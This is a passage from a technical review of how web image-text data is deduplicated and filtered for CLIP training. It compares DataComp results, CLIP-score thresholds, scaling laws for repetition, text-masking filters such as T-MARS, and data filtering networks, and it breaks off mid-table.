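Gadre and colleagues tested deduplication on unfiltered web data in an appendix to DataComp. They worked at the medium scale, with 128 million samples seen in every run, and found duplicates with the method that Webster and colleagues had applied to LAION-2B. Its threshold, $T$, is the relative difference in distance below which two images count as duplicates. Webster and colleagues set $T$ to 0.01, while Gadre and colleagues tried much looser values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which probably removed many images that were only similar. They also combined each setting with a filter that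 keeps the 30 percent of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, which measure the similarity between image and text. The table compares their results with baselines from their main experiments.

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 128M | 17.6% | 0.258 |
| Random 75% | 96.0M | 17.5% | 0.257 |
| Deduplicated, T = 0.1 | 99.8M | 19.5% | 0.275 |
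| Deduplicated, T = 0.2 | 85.9M | 20.0% | 0.277 |
| Random 25% | 32.0M | 15.5% | 0.240 |
| Deduplicated, T = 0.5 | 29.6M | 22.7% | 0.295 |
| CLIP-score filter only | 38.4M | 28.5% | 0.338 |
| Filter and T = 0.1 | 33.5M | 28.8% | 0.337 |
| Filter and T = 0.2 | 30.6M | 28.9% | 0.337 |
| Filter and T = 0.5 | 15.5M | 25.2% | 0.311 |

The paper's tables don't all calculate averages in the same way, so the averages need checking. In the comparison of models trained with and without blurred faces, the same CLIP-score filter has an average of about 0.30, although ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same as here. The filtered runs in the deduplication experiment average 0.337, close to the 0.338 of the filter alone, so these two sets of results appear to use the same calculation.

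Without the filter, deduplication improved accuracy at every setting, and the improvement grew with the number of pairs removed. The smaller dataset alone does not explain this, because training on a random 32 million pairs gave worse results than training on the whole pool. Training on 29.6 million deduplicated pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.1 points over the whole pool, even though the model went through those pairs more than four times.

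But Gadre and colleagues kept the pair with the highest CLIP score from each group of duplicates, so they also selected for captions that match their images. At the loosest threshold, which removed 77 percent of the pool, a group can contain many similar pictures with captions of very different quality, and keeping the highest-scoring pair is close to filtering. A run that kept a random pair from each group would show how much of the gain came from removing duplicates. Abbas and colleagues found that it hardly mattered which copy they kept, but they did not try choosing by CLIP score, and their data had already passed a CLIP-score filter.

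After filtering, deduplication at the two stricter settings raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 or 0.4 points and left the average almost unchanged. The effect may have been small because duplicates were less common among the filtered pairs. With $T$ at 0.1, the method removed 13 percent of the filtered pairs, compared with 22 percent of the whole pool. The filter may also have already selected for matching captions, as deduplication would otherwise have done.

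At the loosest setting, deduplication after filtering lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.3 points. It left 15.5 million pairs, which the model processed about eight times each, so the model may have had too few distinct examples. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on another of the paper's datasets, with only 14.2 million pairs, reached 30.5 percent on ImageNet and an average of 0.328. Gadre and colleagues chose those pairs for their high CLIP scores and for images similar to ImageNet's, so the ImageNet score is unsurprising, but the higher average suggests that loose deduplication also removed useful pairs.

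The experiment may understate the effect of duplicates in larger collections. The medium pool is a random 1 percent of CommonPool. If an image has one other copy in the full pool, that copy has a 1 percent chance of being in the medium pool with it. Sampling therefore breaks up most small groups of duplicates, while an image with 100,000 copies still has about 1,000. Gadre and colleagues did not repeat this test at the larger scales.

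### Memorisation

Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing duplicates may improve accuracy by discouraging memorisation, as earlier work had found for language models. For CLIP, there is little direct evidence. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, proposed a way to measure how strongly CLIP memorises a single pair. They compare a model $f$ whose training data include the pair with a model $g$ trained on the same data without it. For an image $I$ with text $T$, they calculate

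$$A_f=s_f(I,T)-\operatorname{mean}_t s_f(I,t)-\operatorname{mean}_i s_f(i,T)$$

Here $s_f$ is the cosine similarity that model $f$ assigns to an image and a text. The averages run over texts $t$ and images $i$ that neither model was trained on. The memorisation score is $A_f-A_g$. An ordinary photograph with an accurate caption gets a low score because $g$ can match the two without having trained on them. A high score means the match depends on having trained on that particular pair.

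Training two models for every pair would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues measured 5,000 pairs at once, all of which were in the training data of $f$ but not of $g$. They used COCO, a dataset of photographs with human-written captions. When they gave 500 of the images incorrect captions, those pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the rest. They also found that removing the most memorised pairs made the model better at classifying ImageNet images.

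The experiment links memorisation to bad captions, but it did not vary the number of copies, so it does not show the effect of duplicates. If web data behave the same way, a filter that removes mismatched captions may reduce memorisation more than deduplication does. Wang and colleagues also found more memorisation in the text encoder than in the image encoder, and that varying an image's caption during training reduces memorisation. This supports keeping the captions of deleted copies when they are accurate and different.

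The link between duplicates and memorisation is much better established for image generators. Most of these are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews studies in which such models reproduced individual training images. The models can copy a whole picture, part of it, or a template shared by many images.

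*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers duplicated some images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, and trained a diffusion model on the result. Some of the model's outputs were close copies of the duplicated images, and the rest were new. Duplication thus made the model memorise the duplicated images but did not stop it from generalising from the others.

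Developers of image generators have a reason to deduplicate even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because a model that memorises and reproduces training images can expose private or copyrighted material. Aubin and colleagues give memorisation as a reason for removing duplicates, as does *HiDream-O1-Image*. CLIP does not pose this risk directly, because it compares images and texts but does not produce either.

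### Repeated data in language models

Researchers have measured the harm from repetition more precisely in language models trained only on text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters. In every run with repeated data, 90 percent of the text came from documents the model saw once, and the other 10 percent came from a smaller set of documents repeated $R$ times. The total amount of training stayed fixed, so a higher $R$ meant fewer distinct documents in the repeated set.

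The loss on new text, which measures how badly a model predicts it, was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. At the peak it was 1.0 to 4.2 percent higher than for a model trained without repeats. For the largest model, the worst case was repeating a set of 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. A few repeats of a large set did less damage, as did thousands of repeats of a tiny one. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples. They suggest that when a model has limited capacity, fitting the repeated examples reduces its ability to generalise.

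A language model's loss falls slowly as training grows, so a rise of a few percent in loss can correspond to a lot of computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues estimate that in the worst case the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repeats with 67 percent of the computation. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on a curve they fitted to six models.

Repeating all the data equally appears to be less harmful than repeating a small part of it many times. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a whole text corpus up to about four times did almost no harm. Similarly, in DataComp, training on a random half of the medium pool, so that the model saw each image-text pair twice, lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.5 points. Web duplicates are closer to the more harmful kind, since a few images have hundreds of thousands of copies and most have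 few or none.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, asked whether a document counts as a duplicate if it has the same meaning as another but different wording. They took 1,000 documents, translated or otherwise altered each one, and calculated how training on each version would change a model's parameters. In small models, the changes for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, the changes were clearly more alike, so the translation acted more like an exact copy.

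From this they derived a formula for how many independent examples a dataset is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, $K$ is the number of distinct meanings among them, and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and rises as a model treats different wordings of one meaning more alike. If 10 million documents express 1 million meanings, they count as about 5 million independent examples for a weak model with $\rho=0.1$, but only about 1.7 million for a stronger one with $\rho=0.5$.

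Kazdan and colleagues also trained models on limited sets of documents with exact repeats. Having fewer distinct documents hardly affected small models, but the harm grew with model size. The models, again with at most 344 million parameters, were too small to recognise documents with the same meaning, so the researchers used exact repeats instead. The claim that true semantic duplicates harm large language models is therefore an extrapolation from these results.

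These results don't transfer directly to CLIP, which learns by matching images and texts instead of predicting the next token. The CLIP experiments on LAION-440M, LAION-200M and CommonPool all used base-size image encoders (ViT-B/16 or ViT-B/32). If larger image-text models also recognise more pairs as repeats, these experiments would underestimate the benefit of deduplication for the models that cost the most to train.

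## Filtering by CLIP score and how strict to be

Deduplication doesn't remove pairs whose captions don't fit their images. To filter these out, developers usually apply a few simple rules and then discard pairs with a low CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between a trained CLIP model's embeddings of the image and the text. Choosing how much to discard is difficult because a stricter filter leaves better pairs but fewer of them.

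### Simple rules

Gadre and colleagues tested three rules on CommonPool. A language-detection program must identify the caption as English. The caption must have more than two words and more than five characters. The image's shorter side must exceed 200 pixels, and its longer side must be less than three times as long. The bicycle picture captioned "IMG_2187.jpg" fails the caption-length rule because its caption is a single word, but it would pass LAION's looser rule, which requires only five characters.

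At the medium scale, where every model trains on 128 million samples, a model trained on the whole pool reached 17.6 percent on ImageNet. The image-size rule alone raised this to 18.9 percent, the caption rule to 19.9 and the language rule to 21.4. All three together left 29.8 million pairs and gave 22.6 percent, compared with 15.5 percent for a random 32 million. The average over the 38 tasks rose from 0.258 to 0.294. (The paper's summary table has 0.285, which seems to be the result for the language and caption rules without the image rule.)

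None of these rules checks whether the caption describes the picture. A large photograph of a shoe captioned "Free delivery on all orders" would pass all three.

### The CLIP-score threshold

To remove captions that don't match their images, a program drops every pair whose CLIP score is below a threshold. Schuhmann and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 for LAION-400M after inspecting examples by eye. For LAION-5B, they used 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for other languages.

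Even good captions rarely score much above these thresholds, although the measure can reach 1. With the ViT-B/32 model that LAION used, only 1 percent of CommonPool scores above 0.384. Scores also differ between models. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that the top 30 percent of CommonPool starts at 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and at 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. A threshold therefore means little without the name of the model, and Gadre and colleagues mostly describe their filters by the share of the pool they keep.

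Suppose that ViT-L/14 gives a photograph of a sports car a similarity of 0.27 with the caption "Porsche Cayman S", and gives the bicycle picture 0.12 with "IMG_2187.jpg". (The scores are invented, but both captions are from CommonPool.) A threshold of 0.243 keeps the car and removes the bicycle. Some file names do pass this filter, and Gadre and colleagues show one such caption, "Mett.jpg auf www.funpot.net". *Mett* is German for minced pork, so this file name may well describe its picture.

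The LAION-2B recipe combines the 0.28 threshold with a language rule. On CommonPool, the threshold alone keeps about 30 percent of the pairs, and adding the language rule cuts this to 10 percent.

### DataComp's main results

The table shows the main DataComp results at two scales. The retrieval score is the average over the benchmark's three matching tasks.

| Scale | Training set | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval | Average over 38 tasks |
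|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | Whole pool | 128M | 17.6% | 0.219 | 0.258 |
| medium | LAION-2B recipe | 13M | 23.0% | 0.233 | 0.292 |
| medium | Images resembling ImageNet's | 29M | 26.8% | 0.256 | 0.312 |
| medium | Top 30% by CLIP score | 38M | 27.3% | 0.251 | 0.328 |
| medium | Both of the last two filters | 14M | 29.7% | 0.231 | 0.328 |
| xlarge | Whole pool | 12.8B | 72.3% | 0.569 | 0.621 |
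| xlarge | LAION-2B recipe | 1.3B | 75.5% | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| xlarge | Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8B | 76.4% | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| xlarge | Top 30% and resembling ImageNet's | 1.4B | 79.2% | 0.608 | 0.663 |

Gadre and colleagues also built a filter to select images resembling ImageNet's. They first removed pairs with non-English or very short captions, then sorted the remaining images into 100,000 clusters and kept every cluster that was the closest match for at least one ImageNet training image. At the medium scale, adding this filter to the CLIP-score filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points but left the 38-task average unchanged, as one might expect of a filter built from ImageNet images. At the xlarge scale, it also raised the average.

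The CLIP-score filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.7 points at the medium scale and 4.1 at the xlarge scale. The difference may be partly because OpenAI had trained the scoring model on 12.8 billion samples, a hundred times the medium-scale budget, so the filter brings in knowledge that a medium-scale model could not gain from its own training. DataComp does not count this earlier training, but *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) does, to separate filters that rely on a better-trained model from filters that make better use of the same data.

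Retrieval tasks don't follow the general pattern. At the xlarge scale, the LAION-2B recipe did best on retrieval, although it was behind the other two filters on ImageNet. At the medium scale, the combined filter did worse on retrieval than the CLIP-score filter alone, and keeping the top 50 percent by CLIP score (0.262) worked better than keeping the top 30 percent.

The small scale, with a pool of 12.8 million pairs, is another exception. The combined filter averaged 0.144, compared with 0.173 for the CLIP-score filter alone and 0.132 for the whole pool. The combined filter probably left too few pairs, only 1.4 million. The model saw each of them about nine times, as at the larger scales, so repetition alone can't explain the poor result.

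### DataComp-1B

Gadre and colleagues released the best xlarge training set as DataComp-1B. A ViT-L/14 model trained on it reached 79.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 75.5 percent for OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size, trained on about the same number of samples. DataComp-1B is larger than OpenAI's dataset, but size doesn't explain the whole difference. A model trained on a stricter selection of 400 million pairs from CommonPool, as many as OpenAI used, reached 76.3 percent and averaged 0.638 across 38 tasks, compared with 0.617 for OpenAI's model.

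The paper also reports a lead of 6.1 points over a model trained on LAION-2B, but that model came from another group's training run. When Gadre and colleagues trained on LAION-2B with DataComp's own code, they got 75.7 percent, which reduces the lead to 3.5 points.

The lead over LAION-2B seems to come from the filter, not from a better pool. At the large scale, a set selected from CommonPool with the LAION-2B recipe reached 55.3 percent on ImageNet, and an equally large sample of LAION-2B reached 55.7 percent. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compared 1.4-billion-pair versions of DataComp and Re-LAION over a range of training budgets. For two model designs, ImageNet accuracy improved faster with scale on the DataComp version. A third dataset, selected with a specially trained filter, outperformed both datasets on ImageNet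 and retrieval.

### Why an intermediate cut-off works best

Gadre and colleagues tried many cut-offs at the medium scale. The table shows the results for ViT-L/14 scores and, where available, for random subsets of the same size.

| Share of pool kept | Lowest score kept | Passes | ImageNet, filtered | ImageNet, random | 38 tasks, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.364 | 100 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.109 |
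| 10% | 0.295 | 10 | 19.8% | 10.7% | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.266 | 5 | 26.0% | – | 0.322 |
| 30% | 0.243 | 3.3 | 27.3% | – | 0.328 |
| 40% | 0.222 | 2.5 | 26.2% | – | 0.327 |
| 50% | 0.203 | 2 | 25.4% | 17.1% | 0.315 |
| 75% | 0.160 | 1.3 | 21.2% | 17.5% | 0.285 |
| 100% | – | 1 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 0.258 |

A random tenth of the pool scores 6.9 points below the whole pool because it has fewer pairs and they are repeated. The best tenth scores 9.1 points above the random tenth, but most of that gain makes up for the smaller dataset, leaving it only 2.2 points above the whole pool. With half the pool, choosing better pairs adds almost as much (8.3 points), while the smaller dataset lowers the score by only half a point.

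The exact cut-off matters little near the optimum. At the xlarge scale, keeping the top 20, 25 and 30 percent gave ImageNet accuracies of 76.1, 76.8 and 76.4 percent.

Theory also gives a reason to filter when many captions are wrong. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) considers $n$ pairs, of which a fraction $\eta$ are clean, and gives an upper bound on the error without filtering that is proportional to

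$$\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n}}$$

If 30 percent of the pairs are clean, the bound is $3.3/\sqrt{n}$. A perfect filter would leave only the $0.3n$ clean pairs, and the same formula then gives $1/\sqrt{0.3n}$, or $1.8/\sqrt{n}$. Filtering nearly halves the bound even though it discards 70 percent of the pairs. Discarding clean pairs as well would raise the bound, so this simple model also has a best cut-off. Real filters are imperfect, and the formula does not cover repeated pairs.

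How much repetition reduces accuracy depends on the size of the pool. Training on a random tenth of the pool means ten passes over the data at every scale, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 2.5 to 1.0 percent at the small scale, from 17.6 to 10.7 at medium, and from 45.9 to 42.6 at large. The large scale also uses a bigger model and bigger batches. Keeping the same share of pairs can therefore leave too few in a small pool but enough in a larger one.

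### Longer training favours looser filters

Because the cost of repetition grows with the number of passes, the best cut-off should also depend on how long the model trains. To test this, Gadre and colleagues trained some of their small-scale and medium-scale models for ten times as many steps. These are the small-scale results, again with ViT-L/14 scores:

| Share of pool kept | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, 10× steps | 38 tasks, standard | 38 tasks, 10× steps |
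|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| 20% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 0.151 | 0.153 |
| 30% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 0.173 | 0.188 |
| 40% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.168 | 0.207 |
| 50% | 4.5% | 10.4% | 0.160 | 0.203 |
| 100% | 2.5% | 10.2% | 0.133 | 0.196 |

At the standard training length, the top 30 percent of pairs by CLIP score gave twice the ImageNet accuracy of the whole pool. With ten times as many steps, the whole pool gave higher accuracy, 10.2 percent against 8.8 percent. Filtering still slightly improved the 38-task average, but the best share to keep rose to 40 percent. Models trained on the top tenth barely improved with longer training, presumably because they had already learned most of what they could from those 1.3 million pairs.

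At the medium scale, filtering still clearly helped after ten times as many training steps. The top 30 percent by ViT-B/32 score reached 43.6 percent on ImageNet, compared with 37.0 percent for the whole pool, though the lead had shrunk from 10.9 points to 6.6. On the 38-task average, the top 40 percent had overtaken the top 30. Models at both scales trained on the top 30 percent for about 33 passes, but that set was ten times as large at the medium scale.

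Other filters lost more from the longer training. The three simple rules raised medium-scale ImageNet accuracy by 5 points at the standard length but lowered it by 5.3 points with longer training. The recipe behind DataComp-1B reached 40.5 percent, above the whole pool but below the plain CLIP-score filter. DataComp-1B may therefore not remain the best choice for a much longer run at its own scale.

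Other changes to training made less difference. When Gadre and colleagues doubled the batch size, or replaced the Vision Transformer with another type of network, the filters still ranked in almost the same order.

### A scaling law for filtered data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, proposed one that covers both the quality of the pairs and their repetition. They started from a standard formula for the error $y$ after training on $n$ samples:

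$$y=a\,n^{b}+d$$

Here $d$ is the error that remains however long training lasts, and $a$ is a constant. The exponent $b$ is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls, so Goyal and colleagues use it to measure the usefulness of the data. They then assumed that usefulness decays each time the model sees the same data again. On pass $k$ the exponent is

$$b_k=b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(k-1)/\tau}$$

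The half-life $\tau$ is the number of passes after which the exponent has fallen by half. A model that trains on $N$ pairs has seen $jN$ samples by the end of pass $j$, so pass $j$ raises the total by a factor of $j/(j-1)$. The error after $k$ passes is

$$y_k=d+a\,N^{b}\prod_{j=2}^{k}\left(\frac{j}{j-1}\right)^{b_j}$$

Each pass multiplies the part of the error above $d$ by a factor below 1, and this factor gets closer to 1 as the data become stale.

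To fit the formula, they ranked the pairs in the medium pool by T-MARS, a form of CLIP score that ignores text inside the image, and divided the best 40 percent into four bands of 12.8 million pairs each. They then trained models on each band for 2 to 10 passes. For ImageNet error, $b$ was −0.18 for the best band and −0.10 for the worst.

Suppose the best band has a half-life of 4 passes, which fits the finding that it becomes less useful than the worst band after the fourth pass. A model has trained only on the best band, and the developer must choose whether the next 12.8 million samples will be another pass over the same pairs or new pairs from the worst band. The last two columns show how much each choice reduces the error above $d$.

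| Next pass | Exponent for the repeated pairs | Reduction from repeating | Reduction from new, worse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | −0.151 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 3rd | −0.127 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 4th | −0.107 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 5th | −0.090 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 10th | −0.038 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

A fifth pass raises the total from 51.2 to 64 million samples, a factor of 1.25. Repeating old pairs multiplies the error by $1.25^{-0.090}=0.980$, while using new pairs multiplies it by $1.25^{-0.10}=0.978$. From this pass on, new pairs are better even though their captions fit the images less well.

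In practice, developers mix the bands from the start. For $p$ bands of equal size, Goyal and colleagues average the exponents and multiply each half-life by $p$:

$$b_{\text{mix}}^{(k)}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}b_i\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(k-1)/(p\,\tau_i)}$$

The half-life grows because contrastive training compares each image with the captions of other images. A dataset $p$ times as large has $p$ times as many captions for comparison, so the model needs more passes to exhaust them. This agrees with DataComp's finding that larger datasets tolerate more repetition.

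With this formula, they predicted the results for mixtures without training models on any of them. For the medium pool, it predicts that the top 10 percent is best for up to about 100 million samples seen, the top 20 percent from there to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. They then trained models on the mixtures as a check, and the results broadly matched the predictions.

They also compared a LAION-style filter, which keeps a tenth of the medium pool, with no filter. At 128 million samples seen, filtering raised average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool was better.

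The experiments support the main claim, that the best cut-off depends on the training budget, more strongly than the precise form of the law. Goyal and colleagues report that very different parameter values could fit their curves almost equally well, and they chose a grid search after finding other fitting methods unstable. They kept the batch size at 4,096 and say it is unclear whether the parameters would hold for a pool 100 times as large. However, the law closely matched the errors of models that other researchers had trained on up to 34 billion samples.

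### Tests since 2024

The law assumes that training uses every selected pair equally often. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) instead draw pairs at random in proportion to their estimated value, and lower a pair's chance of being drawn again after each draw. The best pairs appear up to 56 times, and many others only a few times.

On the medium pool, keeping the top 20 percent of pairs by quality score gave 35.9 percent on ImageNet and an average of 0.371. Repeating pairs unequally, using the same scores, gave 39.5 percent and 0.378. The two datasets had similar numbers of distinct pairs, 23.9 and 29.4 million, so most of the gain probably came from how often the model saw each pair. Shechter and Carmon also found that the best cut-off depends on the test, because keeping the top 10 percent gave better ImageNet accuracy than the top 20 percent but a lower average. They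 worked only at the small and medium scales.

Most of the other recent tests use language models trained on text alone, and their results differ on how fast the best cut-off loosens as computation grows. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) found that the best share of data to keep grew with computation $C$ in proportion to $C^{0.25}$ on one text collection and $C^{0.14}$ on another. Ten times the computation would multiply the best share by about 1.8 on the first collection and 1.4 on the second. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Saada and colleagues (2025) varied the cut-off across model sizes and training lengths and saw no clear trend. They suggest that Mizrahi and colleagues' result depends on extrapolation.

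Very strict filters can hurt a model early in training because it has to repeat the little text that remains. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a model trained on the top 1 percent of texts by quality had a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, while training on the next 9 percent, with far less repetition, gave a loss of 2.33. But Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that repeating strictly filtered text can work better than using a larger, looser selection when computation is limited.

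In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether any filter helps when computation is plentiful. They applied five filters to 670 million tokens of raw web text, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained long enough, did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the filtered sets. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, still did better with four of the five filtered sets. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the larger models.

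For a realistic pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that dropping the filter would start to help at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is several hundred million times the computation of an xlarge DataComp run, so the result matters little for current practice.

Mohri and colleagues found that tolerance for bad data grew with model size, but this may transfer poorly to image-text data. A language model can still learn which words occur together from a garbled web page, while a mismatched caption trains CLIP to match an image with the wrong text. Goyal and colleagues tested cut-offs only with ViT-B/32 models, so they could not show whether larger CLIP models also benefit from looser filtering.

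## What CLIP scores get wrong and the filters trained to replace them

An image-text pair can get a high CLIP score for reasons that have little to do with what the image shows. For example, the alt-text of a book cover is often the title printed on it, and CLIP recognizes printed text well enough to match the two. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring pairs therefore keeps many images of text.

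### Images that contain their own captions

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition program on almost 2 billion images from LAION-2B. The program found text in 55 percent of them, and a third of all the images contained at least one word of their caption.

To see how much this text contributes to the CLIP score, they painted over it and scored the images again with the same captions. The average score of images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297, below the average of 0.322 for images without text. When they instead painted over areas where other images had text, the score fell only to 0.326, so damage to the picture explains little of the drop.

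Lin and colleagues then sorted images with text by how far the score fell without it, and trained CLIP models on groups of 3 million pairs:

| Fall in score when the text is removed | Average CLIP score before removal | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the score rises) | 0.319 | 12.3% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 7.9% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 3.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.6% |

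Here, models trained on data with higher average CLIP scores performed worse. Captions that repeat the text in an image do more harm than the text itself. A model trained on images without any text reached 16.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for one trained on images whose text shared no words with the caption and 13.1 percent for one trained on a random 3 million pairs.

### Masking the text and scoring again

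Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, examined 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 21 percent of them, text was the only part of the image that matched the caption. In another 19 percent, both the text and the rest of the picture matched, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". Removing every image that contains its caption would also remove these useful pictures, so T-MARS works as follows:

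1. A text detector finds the regions of the image that contain text. It doesn't need to read the text, which makes it about ten times cheaper than text recognition.
2. The program fills each region with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. CLIP scores the masked image against the original caption.
4. The program drops the pairs with the lowest scores. It keeps the original, unmasked images of the others for training.

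Suppose a book cover scores 0.34 and the wine bottle 0.33, so both pass LAION's threshold of 0.28. After masking, the cover might score 0.18 and the bottle 0.29, and only the bottle would pass. (These scores are invented.)

Maini and colleagues isolated the effect of masking by ranking 64 million LAION pairs by either ordinary or masked CLIP score, keeping the top half, and training ViT-B/32 models on 64 million samples. Without further filtering, ImageNet accuracy was 20.4 percent. Filtering by the ordinary score lowered it to 20.1 percent, while filtering by the masked score raised it to 25.8 percent. On DataComp's medium pool, T-MARS reached 33.0 percent on ImageNet, compared with 27.3 percent for the CLIP-score filter, and raised the 38-task average from 0.328 to 0.361.

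The method makes many mistakes on individual pairs. Among the 500 examined by hand, it removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption. But it also removed half of those in which both the text and the picture matched, and 76 of the 234 in which the image had no text and the picture matched.

The effect of T-MARS on retrieval is unclear. The T-MARS paper lists a retrieval score of 32.8 for the CLIP-score filter and 29.4 for T-MARS, which would mean that T-MARS did worse. But 32.8 is also the CLIP-score filter's average over all tasks, and the retrieval scores of three other baselines match their averages too, so the retrieval column probably contains the wrong numbers. Gadre and colleagues reported 25.1 for the same CLIP-score filter. *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters* (Abbas, Rusak and colleagues, 2024) lists T-MARS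 at 22.5.

### Removing all images with text

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested the simpler rule of dropping every image that contains text. They started with 1.1 billion pairs, about 40 percent of which had text in the image, and trained ViT-B/16 models on four versions of the data. Every model trained on about 11 billion samples.

| Training set | ImageNet accuracy | COCO, text found for image | COCO, image found for text |
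|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.66% | 57.36% | 41.34% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.18% | 57.32% | 41.31% |
| 0.7 billion without text in the image | 70.77% | 58.30% | 42.54% |
| All pairs, with the text blurred | 68.34% | 57.84% | 41.48% |

The random subset shows that the gain of about 2 points doesn't come from using fewer pairs. Blurring the text didn't help on ImageNet, perhaps because a blurred book cover still has a caption that matches nothing visible in the image.

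Removing images with text also made the model much harder to mislead. Cao and colleagues added a wrong category name to every ImageNet test image, choosing one that CLIP easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy fell to 35.73 percent for the model trained on all the pairs, but only to 68.78 percent for the model trained without images containing text.

They acknowledge that their model may lose the ability to read, and argue that a separate program should do the reading. Lin and colleagues measured this effect using BLIP, a model that can match images with texts, answer questions and write captions. They trained it on 3 million pairs from LAION-2B and then fine-tuned it for each task. The ImageNet row shows results for CLIP models trained on the same kinds of data. The COCO and TextCaps rows show the share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first.

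| Test | Random pairs | No text in images | Only images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (CLIP) | 13.1 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| Questions about ordinary photographs (VQAv2) | 71.1 | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| Questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | 15.4 | 13.7 | 19.1 |
| Finding ordinary photographs (COCO) | 48.9 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| Finding photographs that contain text (TextCaps) | 56.3 | 31.8 | 70.1 |

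Removing images with text from the training data raised the ImageNet score by 3 points but lowered the score for finding photographs that contain text by nearly 25. It made almost no difference on questions about ordinary photographs. This filtering would do little harm to a model meant to sort pet photographs, but it would remove examples that a model needs to learn to read receipts. The experiment is small, and a larger model might learn to read from fewer images with text.

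*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) supports this with the opposite experiment, training image encoders without captions and only on images that contained text. Scores on reading text and charts were highest with the strictest selection, which kept 1.3 percent of the images. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an entry in the DataComp competition, also warns against simply removing images with text. For Llama 3, Meta instead added text extracted from images to the captions.

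### Training a model to filter

T-MARS changes the image but still uses OpenAI's CLIP for the score. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a different model would choose better pairs by filtering DataComp's medium pool with many CLIP models and training a new model on each selection.

Models that classified images more accurately did not necessarily filter training data better. One model whose ImageNet accuracy was 30 percent below that of OpenAI's CLIP selected equally good training data. *The Devil is in the Details* also reports that a CLIP model stronger than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was no better at filtering.

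The quality of the filter's own training data mattered more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC12M, a fairly clean dataset, and gradually replaced these pairs with unfiltered web data. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell steadily, but their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as even a small part of the data was unfiltered. The datasets they selected were then only slightly better than the whole pool. A likely reason is that training on mismatched pairs teaches a model to score such pairs highly.

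The team built its best filter, which it calls a data filtering network, or DFN, in four steps:

1. Start with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model.
2. Train it on 357 million pairs whose captions people had checked.
3. Fine-tune it on the training sets of ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs.
4. Score all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool and keep the top 15 percent. The result is the dataset DFN-2B.

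The table compares DFN with the recipe behind DataComp-1B at two of DataComp's scales.

| Scale | Filter | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | DataComp-1B recipe | 63.1% | 0.498 | 0.537 |
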